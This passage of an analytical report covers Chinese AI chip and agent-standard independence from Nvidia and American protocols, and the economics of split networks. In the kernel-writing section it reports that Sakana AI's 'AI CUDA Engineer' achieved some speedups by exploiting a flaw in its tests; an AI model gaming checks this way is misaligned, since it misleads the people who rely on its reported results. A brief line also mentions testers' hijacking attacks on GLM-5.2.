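By October 2026 some outside experts thought Huawei's ecosystem was already "mature and well developed", as Shan and Patel (2026) put it in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. The complaints came before Huawei opened CANN's code in August 2025, so both judgements could have been right at the time. But Shan and Patel were looking mainly at software by DeepSeek, which has exceptional engineers and a lot of help from Huawei. An ordinary company's experience may still be closer to the intern's.

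Sales have changed faster. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) takes these figures from the market research company IDC. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story.

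These shares count chips, not computing power. IDC doesn't say which Nvidia models it counted or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, as the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia's share of computing power could be lower than 34% if most were weaker chips made for the Chinese market, or considerably higher if many were top models.

The figures also don't show that Chinese developers prefer CANN, since many would have bought Nvidia's chips if both governments had allowed it. But even people who learn a system because they have no choice write code and post answers that help later developers.

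### Ways to make moving cheaper

Opening CANN's code lets outside developers find and fix faults themselves. Previously they often had to wait for Huawei, which sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help rewrite their CUDA code. This help is expensive, and Huawei can't give it to every customer.

Another approach is to write kernels in a language that doesn't belong to any one chipmaker. DeepSeek uses TileLang, which is open source. The programmer describes how to divide and move the data, and a compiler produces the detailed instructions for the chip. DeepSeek reports that its TileLang kernels run at competitive speeds on Nvidia chips.

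On 30 September DeepSeek released a version of TileLang for Ascend, along with five libraries for tasks such as multiplying matrices and sending data between chips. Each library corresponds to something DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*. DeepSeek also said that every TileLang operation it uses in training now has a fast counterpart on Ascend. The word "counterpart" suggests that engineers still tune a separate version for each chip. TileLang probably makes the second version much easier to write, but doesn't eliminate the work.

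Automatic conversion works best for finished models. A developer can train a model on Nvidia's chips, export it to ONNX, an open file format that McMahon compares to a PDF, and run it on Ascend. However, some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly, and new designs like V4's are the most likely to cause trouble. Huawei is also making its chips more familiar to programmers. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR Just Won Over Chinese Customers by Mimicking CUDA* describes a CUDA-like way of programming the 950PR. CUDA programmers should therefore need less training, but existing CUDA code won't necessarily run unchanged.

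AI systems that write kernels could eventually matter more than any of these. The task suits them because a program can check a new kernel's output against a slow but reliable version, then time it. In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its "AI CUDA Engineer" could turn PyTorch code into CUDA kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders soon found that the system had achieved some of its results by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and Sakana acknowledged the problem.

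AI models have become much better programmers since then, so a lack of good tests may now limit this approach more than a lack of skill. AI won't necessarily close the gap in speed, because it can tune CUDA kernels too and has far more public CUDA code than CANN code to learn from. But it can reduce the value of Nvidia's large community of experts. If a company can get a decent Ascend kernel overnight without hiring a specialist, the shortage of such specialists matters less.

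### A cost that comes back with each new model

Huawei will have to keep working on compatibility. V4's new design required new kernels even on Nvidia's chips, and the next design probably will too. New generations of chips and new number formats also add work. Nvidia has to keep doing this work too, but it gets more help from outsiders.

Adapting software to Chinese chips is getting easier, and a few companies do most of the work. DeepSeek and Huawei did most of the adaptation for V4 and have published much of it, so others can download the result to run V4 on Ascend. A research institute that has spent ten years writing its own CUDA code would still have to rewrite that code or pay someone else to. For a country that mainly wants to run popular open-weight models, software is therefore a fairly weak reason to stay with Nvidia. Chip supply is likely to be a bigger obstacle to leaving, as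 is performance if Huawei's chips turn out to be much slower.

So far, the attempt to stop relying on Nvidia has made some important software more portable. DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of its MegaMoE kernel in April, but the code it released in December for running its models supports both Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek has good reason to maintain versions for both companies' chips while it uses both. Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027, and it might then release Nvidia versions late or not at all.

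American developers could still adapt the Ascend code themselves, as long as DeepSeek keeps publishing it. A lasting technical split would become much more likely if Chinese companies stopped releasing their kernels, or if either government banned its engineers from working on shared projects such as PyTorch.

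## Can AI agents built to different national standards work together?

Two AI agents can work together even if they run on completely different chips, because each receives only the other's messages. But they need a common message format, and each needs some reason to believe that the other is what it claims to be. The best-known formats come from American companies, and China published its own national series in June 2026.

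Software can probably translate between the two sets of standards fairly easily. Reconciling how they identify agents is harder, because the Chinese standards rely on codes from registration bodies, and officials plan to make those codes mandatory.

### What agents have to agree on

When a purchasing agent at one company wants a price from a sales agent at another, the two systems have to settle five things:

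- identity: which agent this is, and which company answers for it
- description: what the agent can do and where it takes requests
- discovery: how one agent finds another
- messages: how to send a request, report progress and return a result
- tool calls: how an agent uses other software, such as a stock database

Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to handle tool calls. A company gives the model a rough description of what a data source holds and how to use it, and the model determines when to use it. At a summit in India, Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that before MCP, companies wrote custom code to connect a model to their systems and had to rewrite it if they changed suppliers (Digital Watch, *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

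Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how agents describe themselves, find each other and exchange messages. Each agent has an "agent card", a short file in JSON (a common text format for structured data). The card must give the agent's name, version, skills, input and output types, and the addresses where it takes requests, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the owner's website, so any agent that knows the web address can fetch it. Nobody has to register in a central directory, as VIPS's *A2A Agent Card* points out.

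An agent that has read the card can send a message, track the resulting task and cancel it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls its approach "opaque execution", meaning that agents can cooperate without revealing their plans or tools.

A2A leaves identity mostly to the companies involved. A card can list security methods and carry a digital signature, but both are optional. A signature helps show that nobody has altered the card, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide. It doesn't show that the signer is honest, since a swindler can sign a card too. In *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, a talk at a United Nations telecommunications workshop on 2 June, Fayad (2026) counted "zero" standards that covered every layer of agent identity. China published its series about three weeks later.

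### Who runs MCP and A2A, and who uses them in China

The Agentic AI Foundation now governs both protocols. It is part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic contributed MCP when the foundation launched in December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Agentic AI Foundation launches with MCP, other AI agent standards* (2025).

A2A began at Google, which released it in April 2025 and handed it over to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August. A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. The foundation says more than 150 organisations support A2A.

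Chinese companies belong to the Agentic AI Foundation too. Huawei and Lenovo were among the new members it announced in February 2026. Alibaba joined in August, when membership reached 247, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Alibaba also contributed to the four projects that the foundation added in October. Huawei's membership suggests that American trade restrictions haven't yet closed this route to cooperation, but membership doesn't show how much influence the Chinese companies have.

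MCP is also used in China. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported that Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba had all adopted it by March 2026, but that linking their platforms still took custom adapters. It described an office worker in Beijing who exported data by hand because a logistics agent couldn't accept the stock list his agent had produced. MCP alone would not have solved his problem, because it connects an agent to tools and data. A2A is the protocol for handing work to another agent.

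China had several protocols of its own by then. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system based on one of them, the Agent Network Protocol. Its backers include engineers from Huawei and China's three big telecommunications carriers. Agents in this system can declare that they also support A2A or MCP. In May 2026 CAICT, the research institute that tests Chinese models, launched another, the Trusted Handshake Protocol, according to GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute, together with the industry* (2026).

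### China's seven-part series

On 26 June 2026 China's standards authorities released GB/Z 185-2026, *Artificial Intelligence – Agent Interconnection*, a series that more than 70 organisations helped to write. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) justifies the series by arguing that MCP and A2A have not produced a consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs. The series introduces a set of Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP), according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

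| Part | What it covers | Nearest equivalent in A2A or MCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall architecture, with separate "domains" for users, agents, identity management, connection services and outside resources | A2A's layers for data, operations and transport |
| 2 | Identity codes: their structure, assignment and management | None |
| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Security methods that each company chooses for itself |
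| 4 | Descriptions of what agents can do, and how to register and update them | The agent card |
| 5 | Discovery | A card at a fixed web address |
| 6 | Interaction between two agents, in groups, or a mixture | A2A messages and tasks |
| 7 | Tool calls | MCP |

Parts 2 and 3 differ most from the American protocols. A registration provider checks an agent, opens an account for it, and issues it a unique code. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact, whereas companies that use A2A can decide how strict to be.

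A similar design from researchers in Beijing gives more of the mechanics. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not the national standard, and its "AIP" stands for Agent Interaction Protocol, the part that carries messages. Registration works like this:

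1. A company applies to a registration server, where staff review the application by hand and assign an identity code.
2. The company takes the code to a certificate authority, which checks the agent's details against the registration server's records.
3. The authority tests whether the company controls the web domain it has named, then issues a digital certificate.

When two agents connect, they exchange certificates. Each signs a record of the exchange with its secret key, which proves that the certificate is its own and not one copied from another agent.

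### Guidance now, probably law later

The "Z" in GB/Z marks the series as guidance, so companies don't have to follow it. Zhu Meina, a standards official, said issuing the standards as guidance leaves room for different technical approaches and for trial and error, as Yan Cui (严翠) reported in *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* (2026). She also said the authorities would make the identity-code standards mandatory "in due course". SESEC expects the authorities to run pilots and gather feedback first.

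More than 50 companies were piloting the series in June. Registration bodies had issued just over 2,000 codes by late July, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). China's AI Plus policy aims for agents to be far more widespread than that by 2027.

China's robot codes show how quickly a voluntary code can become compulsory. By May 2026 a Chinese platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 humanoid robots. On 6 November the industry ministry proposed rules that would give every kind of robot a code under a national standard. The standard is formally voluntary, but ifeng notes that a standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation cites it. A regulation could cite the agent codes in the same way, even if the standards authorities still classed them as voluntary.

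### The American initiative

The US government supports agent protocols that industry develops, and has not written one itself. CAISI launched the government's AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry set standards while promoting American leadership in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agents' security and identity.

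The announcement's stated aims are for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to act securely and "interoperate smoothly across the digital ecosystem". Another is to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims partly conflict, because a foreign government has less reason to welcome a shared protocol if Washington presents it as a means of dominance.

Any resulting standards would be voluntary. Austin Marin, CAISI's acting director, compared them to brake lights, which he said are red because industry agreed on the colour, not because of a mandate. However, American safety regulations now require red brake lights, which shows that voluntary standards can become law in the United States too.

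At the same summit Sihao Huang, a White House adviser, said that several countries and companies had tried to build closed versions of the internet, but none had reached the scale of the World Wide Web. He presented open American protocols as the AI equivalent of the web. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, is more combative. It treats the NIST initiative partly as a way to compete in international standards bodies, which it says Chinese organisations often dominate.

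The initiative had produced little by the summer. In early July, the Congressional Research Service knew of no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI, according to *China Is Writing the Rules for Global AI Agent Interoperability* (Nair, 2026). So a company that wants to connect the two sides has to link AIP to the industry's protocols rather than to an American government standard.

### A German buyer asks a Chinese supplier for a quote

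A German pump maker's agent might use A2A to request a price for 5,000 bearings from a supplier in Ningbo whose agent uses AIP. A gateway between them would convert messages from one protocol to the other. The Chinese side of this example follows Liu and colleagues' design.

1. **Discovery.** The German agent looks for an agent card on the supplier's website but finds none, because the supplier has registered with a Chinese discovery server instead. The gateway could publish a card for the supplier or forward the search to that server. But discovery servers keep lists of other servers they trust and search only among those. If the gateway isn't on the list, it gets no answer.
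2. **Description.** The supplier's record contains its agent's identity code, abilities, technical features and addresses. Most of this fits into an agent card, and A2A allows extensions, which could hold the code. The gateway can copy the code correctly but can't tell the German company whether to trust the body that issued it.
3. **Authentication.** Each agent presents a certificate. The supplier's agent expects one from an authority that it recognises, with a matching identity code, and the German agent has neither. The gateway can pass on the German company's ordinary web certificate, but it can't make the supplier's system accept it. The exchange stops here unless someone has made arrangements in advance.
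4. **Request.** If authentication succeeds, the German agent sends its order details and delivery date. The gateway repackages them as an AIP message from a "leader", the agent that sets the task, to a "partner", the agent that carries it out. Both protocols support direct replies, continuous streams and notifications, so most of this work consists of matching one set of labels to another. Group conversations would take more work, because AIP can send one message to many agents through a shared queue.
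5. **Tool calls.** The supplier's agent checks its stock and price list, using either the Chinese tool protocol or MCP. The German agent never sees this step, so the gateway has nothing to translate.
6. **Quote.** The price and delivery date come back, and the gateway converts them to A2A. It can't establish whether the agent had authority to bind the supplier. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, points out that an agent's commitment can look like an ordinary transaction from the outside. The German company therefore needs separate proof that the supplier stands behind the offer.

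If the companies already know each other, they could get past the third step by, for example, exchanging certificates under a contract and setting their systems to accept them. Guidance documents don't forbid this today, although the supplier would be departing from the standard.

The German company could instead register its agent in China, if the registration providers accept foreign applicants. It would then have a valid code, but a Chinese provider could suspend that code mid-contract. Or the gateway could register under its own name and vouch for the German company. The supplier's records would then identify the gateway instead of the German company, which would undermine the traceability that Chinese officials want.

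### Format differences and trust differences

The fourth step is a format problem, where both sides mean the same thing but write it differently. A2A has this problem even between its own versions. In July 2025 its developers renamed the card's file from agent.json to agent-card.json, and version 1.0 later replaced the status "working" with "TASK_STATE_WORKING", as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. An old agent might fail to find a new one or misunderstand its replies. A programmer can fix this with a little code, without anyone's permission.

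The third step is a trust problem. The supplier's agent could understand the German certificate perfectly and still refuse it.

The same thing has happened on the web. In 2015 Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC, a Chinese certificate authority, after an Egyptian company working under its authority had issued unauthorised certificates for Google's websites. CNNIC's certificates were already in the right format, so a format converter could not have solved the problem.

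But the web also shows that trust can cross borders without a treaty. Browser makers choose which certificate authorities to accept, and their lists work in most countries because governments have mostly left the choice to them. If Chinese law required a code from an approved Chinese provider, neither the German buyer nor its supplier could waive the requirement, and a European identity authority would need Beijing's recognition.

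For agents built to different national standards to work together, governments would probably have to reach an agreement. They would have to settle what checks a registration body makes, who pays when it certifies an impostor, and how fast each side must report a revoked identity. Recognizing each other's safety tests would raise similar questions.

China made a first offer on 17 July 2026 with its Global Cooperation Initiative on agents, whose ten points include mutual recognition of digital identities, according to Nair. The initiative is not binding, and recognition would do little for the German company unless it worked in both directions.

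Engineers have proposed tools that such an agreement could use. Zhou and colleagues suggest "verifiable credentials", digital statements about an agent that can come from different issuers, but their framework excludes communication between agents registered in different network domains, which is the hard part of the German company's problem. *MACP* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, combines a gateway with a trusted centre that issues identities and credentials, so both sides would still have to trust the centre.

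### Bridge within China, barrier around it

The domestic case for the Chinese series is fairly strong. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which led the drafting, says the standards will turn isolated systems into a network and help small companies connect to the main platforms. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state television report that companies could also reuse standard components and launch products sooner.

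If ten platforms each have their own format, connecting every pair takes 45 adapters, compared with at most ten with a common format. Foreign companies could also benefit, because they would need one gateway to AIP rather than one for each Chinese platform. Whether anyone would pay to build that gateway depends on the economics of converters.

Most of the claimed savings, though, are still predictions from the bodies behind the series. The savings also depend on Chinese companies giving up, or at least connecting, the other protocols they have been promoting.

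The main reason to think the series creates a barrier is the plan for mandatory codes. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need one, which would directly affect European companies' access to the market. If registration involves a manual review, as in Liu and colleagues' design, a foreign company could wait weeks for approval while its Chinese competitors are already selling. Even a fair process would be a burden for a small exporter that wants to answer a few Chinese enquiries a year.

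The barrier could also spread. China has published an English version of the standards, plans Russian and Arabic ones, and wants to promote them with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). SESEC thinks China is highly likely to take its protocols to international standards bodies. But translations help outsiders comply, and a protocol that many countries helped revise might be easier to connect to than a purely Chinese one.

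For now the series probably does more to connect Chinese systems than to cut them off, because it is voluntary and Chinese companies still work on MCP and A2A. A mandatory rule could reverse that, depending on how it treats foreigners. If they can register on equal terms, or use an identity from a recognised authority at home, the code will be a modest administrative burden. The code would matter much more if the rule also covered foreign agents that merely contact a Chinese company, and only Chinese providers could issue the codes. The German agent could then fail to get a quote even if it implemented AIP perfectly.

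## What do network effects add, and what is lost when a network is split?

If a German pump maker's AI agent can't get a quote from a supplier in Ningbo, the pump maker loses a supplier and the supplier loses a customer. Estimating the total loss from a split requires adding up all these lost links, and economists disagree about how to do that. By one common formula, dividing a network 60/40 destroys almost half of its value. By another, the same split destroys about 15% of the value for a network with 100 users, but only about 3% for a network with a billion.

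The same theory helps explain two earlier steps: how much a government has to pay to start a rival network, and why companies with large networks often prefer to keep them incompatible with others.

### A product that improves as others join

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) sets out the standard model. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of y users. People must buy before they know how big each network will be, so they act on expectations. In equilibrium, those expectations turn out to be right.

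In a simplified version with two companies, suppose there are 100 potential buyers, whose basic values (r) are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Each user in a network adds 50 cents to what everyone in it is willing to pay, and production costs nothing. If the products are compatible, all 100 people buy, and each company sells 50 units at $50. If they are incompatible, each company sells 40 units at $40. The price falls because the product is worth less, and 20 people no longer buy. The combined benefit to buyers and companies falls by 36%.

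Markets for incompatible products can also have several equilibria, including some in which one company takes the whole market because everyone expects it to. A government can therefore help its own system before the system is good, by persuading buyers that it will win. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) lists ample funds and a convincing plan for future products among the things that may lead buyers to expect a company to win.

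Katz and Shapiro find that companies with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole. Companies with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. A shared standard needs everyone's consent, but one company can build a converter alone, unless another company finds a legal way to stop it.

AI chips fit this pattern well, since Huawei wrote the plug-in that connects PyTorch to its chips and Nvidia has little reason to help. China's agent standards fit it badly, because the smaller system is adding identity checks that make connection harder. The companies in the model only want profit, whereas a ministry may care more about knowing who is behind each agent.

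Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the choice of a standard as a game between two players. Each gets a payoff of C if they adopt the same standard and B if each adopts its own favourite. The player whose favourite becomes the shared standard also gets a bonus, D. As long as C is larger than B, both would rather share a standard than split, but a large D makes them fight over whose standard to share.

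A government that fears being cut off may value its independence so highly that B is larger than C. It would then choose a split over sharing the other side's standard, even if engineers found a better technical compromise.

### How an early lead can become permanent

Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) showed how chance can decide between two technologies. The best-known version of the argument is his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

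In the model, half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable with every buyer who has already chosen it. Suppose each buyer's favourite is worth $20 more to them than the alternative, and each earlier adopter adds $2 to a technology's value. Someone who prefers A will choose B once B is more than ten adopters ahead. From then on both kinds of buyer choose B, so its lead keeps growing and A never recovers, even if A is the better technology.

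A small subsidy for the trailing technology doesn't close the gap with the leader, so it changes nothing, while a large one can tip the whole market and drive the leader out. Arthur describes trying to keep both technologies healthy as a policy on "a razor-edge".

AI is probably less prone to lock-in than Arthur's model suggests. The model assumes that nobody owns the technologies and that buyers never replace what they bought, but data centres replace their chips every few years, which gives a rival another chance. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off. This may happen in chip software, where the tenth good program for multiplying tables of numbers adds much less than the first.

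*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that people who already own an old technology can hold back a good new standard, because whoever switches first bears most of the burden of temporary incompatibility. A market can also switch too readily, because people who leave don't consider the harm to those who stay behind on a shrinking network.

### The subsidy a newcomer needs

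A user will move to a new network if the offer makes up for everything they give up. The smallest subsidy that works is therefore:

*the incumbent's network benefit − the newcomer's network benefit + the switching cost − the newcomer's own advantage*

The last term covers any advantage in quality or price. Without the switching cost, this is essentially the discount that Farrell and Klemperer derive for a newcomer facing an established network.

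In a hypothetical network of 100 users, each person values a connection to each other person at $1. Switching costs $20, and a newcomer's product is worth $40 more to each user, leaving connections aside. The first person to move gives up 99 connections and gains none, so they need a subsidy of 99 + 20 − 40 = $79. Once ten people have moved, the next one would trade 89 connections in the old network for ten in the new one and needs only $59. Each move cuts the required subsidy by $2. After 40 moves, the rest will switch without payment, and the subsidies total $1,600.

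All of that money is needed only because people don't coordinate their move. If everyone moved together, each person would keep all 99 connections and be $20 better off with no subsidy. Farrell and Klemperer describe a contract in which the seller promises a very low price if few others join and a normal price if everyone does. If people believe the promise, they all join, and the seller never has to charge the low price. Such contracts are rare, partly because buyers doubt that a new company could afford to keep its promise.

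A government's promise is easier to believe. A government can also order the first users to join instead of bargaining with them, as China reportedly did when it told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Those users may still have to accept slower chips and rewrite their software.

The incumbent can respond by cutting its own price, which reduces the newcomer's advantage and raises the subsidy needed dollar for dollar. Farrell and Saloner find that even a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. A state can survive a price war longer than most companies can, but the war makes the project more expensive.

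Customers who don't yet have a system are much easier to win because they have no switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer point out that switching costs can help a newcomer that goes only for new customers, since the incumbent may prefer to keep prices high for its locked-in customers. A country planning its first large data centre is therefore a better target for a newcomer than one whose engineers have ten years of CUDA code.

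That country should look beyond the opening offer. Farrell and Klemperer call the usual pattern "bargain-then-ripoff", in which sellers compete hard for a customer, then charge more once leaving has become expensive. A state-backed supplier might ask for diplomatic support instead of a higher price.

### Splitting 100 users

In a network of 100 people, each person can contact 99 others, which makes 9,900 links if each direction counts separately. If the network splits into blocs of 60 and 40, the larger bloc has 60 × 59 = 3,540 links and the smaller has 40 × 39 = 1,560. The split therefore removes 4,800 links and leaves 5,100.

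A converter that preserves half the value of each link between the blocs would save the equivalent of 2,400 links, halving the loss. If instead ten people in each bloc joined both networks, those 20 could reach everyone. The only broken links would be between the 50 people who use just the first network and the 30 who use just the second, for a loss of 2 × 50 × 30 = 3,000 links.

| Arrangement | Loss, if every link is worth the same |
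|---|---|
| 60/40 split with no connection | 48% |
| Ten people on each side join both networks | 30% |
| Converter that keeps half the value of links between blocs | 24% |

When a fifth of users multi-home, meaning they use both networks, they prevent more than a third of the damage from the split. In AI, these could be large trading companies or cloud providers that can afford to run two systems.

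People in the smaller bloc lose more contacts. Someone in the bloc of 60 loses 40, while someone in the bloc of 40 loses 60. With a 90/10 split the total loss is only 18%, but each person in the small bloc loses 90 of their 99 contacts. The worldwide loss can therefore be small even if a few countries lose nearly all the benefit they got from the network.

Converters reduce the harm from a split, but they also make it cheaper to start a rival network. In the subsidy example, a half-value converter cuts the amount the first person to move needs from $79 to $29.50, and the total from $1,600 to $450.

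Farrell and Saloner (1992) found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* that a converter between networks can leave people worse off overall. Suppose 100 people share a network in which each link to another person is worth $1, and 40 of them, who choose as a group, like a second product $35 better. Without a converter, each of the 40 gets $99 from the shared network or 39 + 35 = $74 from their own, so they stay. With a converter that preserves half the value of links between the two networks, their own gives each of them 39 + 30 + 35 = $104, so they leave. They gain $5 each, or $200 in total, but each of the 60 people they leave behind loses $20, or $1,200 in total.

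Real converters have other weaknesses. A company can block them, and Farrell and Simcoe mention that Nintendo used an encryption chip to stop Atari from making Nintendo games run on Atari machines. They also cite research on device drivers, the programs that translate between an operating system and equipment such as printers. These drivers are widely thought to be the most common cause of system failures. Farrell and Simcoe think a common standard may work better than a converter where traffic is heavy and performance matters. Those conditions are more typical of the links between AI chips than of an occasional request for a price.

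### Are all links worth the same?

The 48% figure relies on Metcalfe's law, the claim that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, 2006) blames the law for helping to justify the rush for growth at any cost during the internet bubble.

Odlyzko and Tilly's main objection to Metcalfe's law, in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, is that it treats all connections as equally valuable. Most people care a lot about a few contacts and very little about most of the others. If a user's most valuable contact is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then n contacts are worth roughly log n. Multiplying by n users gives a total value of n log n, the formula they propose.

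Under this formula, the 60/40 split of 100 users costs about 15% instead of 48%. The gap widens as the network grows:

| Users before a 60/40 split | Loss if value grows with the number of links | Loss if value grows as n log n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 15% |
| 1 million | 48% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 48% | 3% |

According to the Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), Odlyzko and Tilly calculated that joining two networks of about a million members each, the reverse of a split, would add 5% to their combined value, while Metcalfe's law predicts a gain of 100%.

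Metcalfe pointed out in his reply, *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, that nobody, himself included, had yet fitted either formula to real networks. He thought his law applied mainly to smaller networks approaching critical mass. *Metcalfe's Law*, a commentary published on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that later figures from companies such as Facebook and Tencent fit the original law better. But company figures are an imperfect test because they measure what a company earns from its users, which also rises when it improves its product or learns to sell more advertising.

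When a network splits, the two formulas differ mostly in what they assume about replacing lost contacts. The n log n formula assumes that people in any network, however small, have a most valuable contact, a second most valuable, and so on, each worth as much as in a larger network. This is reasonable if people already deal mainly with others in their bloc, or can find new partners there who are nearly as good. If the split cuts off contacts at random, people lose their best ones as often as their worst, and the expected loss is again 48%.

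The German pump maker would lose little by being cut off from Ningbo if it could buy similar bearings from Italy at a slightly higher price. But if only the Ningbo factory makes the part it needs, losing that one link could matter more than losing a thousand others. Estimates of the losses from an AI split should therefore depend more on how easily people can replace what they lose than on how many people are on each side.

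### Which network effects exist in AI?

Network effects in AI could plausibly come from developer tools, usage data, agents that deal with other agents, and shared fixes. The evidence for each varies a lot.

**Developer tools** provide the best evidence. When DeepSeek released V4, widely used open-source programs mostly worked on Nvidia's chips straight away but ran very slowly on AMD's, as an indirect network effect would predict. But AMD closed much of the gap within a month, and Huawei avoided the problem by working with DeepSeek beforehand. So a rival chipmaker can overcome this effect for a popular model by hiring a team of good engineers. This is harder for thousands of obscure programs that nobody will pay to rewrite.

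The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that economists have overused the idea of network externalities, and that ownership and contracts can solve many of the supposed problems. Nvidia's experience with CUDA partly supports their argument. The company owns CUDA, so it profits when more people write software for the platform, and it has paid for free tools and libraries for years. It has no such reason to make the same code run on Huawei's chips.

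**Data from use** could create a loop in which more users provide more conversations to learn from, and the improved model attracts more users. This loop does not seem to be decisive, since ChatGPT has had a far larger consumer audience than Claude, yet Anthropic has remained at the frontier alongside OpenAI. The loop could still exist for particular kinds of data. Programmers make up a large part of Anthropic's business, and their work may be more useful for training than casual chats.

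Distillation weakens the loop further, because a follower can learn from the leader's outputs without having its users. Open-weight models mostly bypass the loop. When a bank runs DeepSeek V4 on its own servers, for example, DeepSeek normally learns nothing from the bank's customers. A state that gives its models away to spread its system gains influence but loses much of the data from their use.

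**Agents that deal with other agents** should have a direct network effect, like telephones. So far there is more evidence of preparation than of use, because counts of A2A's supporters and of Chinese agent codes don't show how many agents from different companies do business with each other. A purchasing agent needs only a few dozen good suppliers, so its value to its owner probably grows more slowly than Metcalfe's law implies as the network grows. This effect could become the most important of the four if agents take over a large share of trade.

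**Shared fixes** help everyone who uses the same software. For example, other users of Nvidia's program for running models could adopt the fix that SemiAnalysis wrote for V4-Pro. Knowledge of attacks may spread too. GLM-5.2 resisted every published hijacking attack that American testers tried. Its developer may have learned from those attacks, or the attacks may have been out of date.

People can get this benefit without a single network, as long as they publish what they find in a form that others can use. Sharing also carries a risk, because a flaw in software that everyone runs exposes everyone at once. With two separate systems, one bug would be less likely to disable both, but each system would have fewer people looking for its bugs.

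### How easily people change models

Consumers are quick to try a new model. In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within about three weeks of its release, despite ChatGPT's two-year head start. Many people probably kept both apps rather than switching, but using competing services side by side, known as multi-homing, also works against a lasting split.

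Companies that use models through an API can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and rerunning their tests. With the Model Context Protocol, they also don't have to rebuild their connections to databases and other tools.

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it did about two-thirds of the work of switching suppliers in roughly four months, even though it is a large military with its own approval process for each new version. But it was moving between American suppliers, which is easier than changing the whole stack.

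Switching models may become harder as companies rely more on agents, because a company that has spent a year adjusting instructions, permissions and safety checks to one model can't assume that another will behave the same way. Even so, models seem to be among the easiest parts of the AI stack to replace. A government that subsidised only a model could gain users quickly but lose them just as fast when another good model came out.

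### Estimates of the economic cost

IMF economists estimated in 2021 that technological decoupling could cost many economies around 5% of their GDP. The estimate combines the effects of less high-tech trade, a shift of workers and capital into less productive industries, and a slower spread of foreign knowledge. It covers far more than AI and assumes a severe break between the main technology powers.

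A newer IMF estimate, cited by Toledo and Montes-Rojas, puts the loss from economic fragmentation lower, at 0.4% to 1% of global output by 2027, or roughly $0.5 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and different degrees of separation.

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) treats AI data centres, chips and model weights as a special kind of capital that countries buy from each other. Political distance makes it more expensive to invest abroad, so less of this capital reaches the countries where it would be most productive. Companies can borrow only against the capital they own, which makes a fall in investment worse.

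They report the following losses, measured as a share of everything people consume over their lifetimes:

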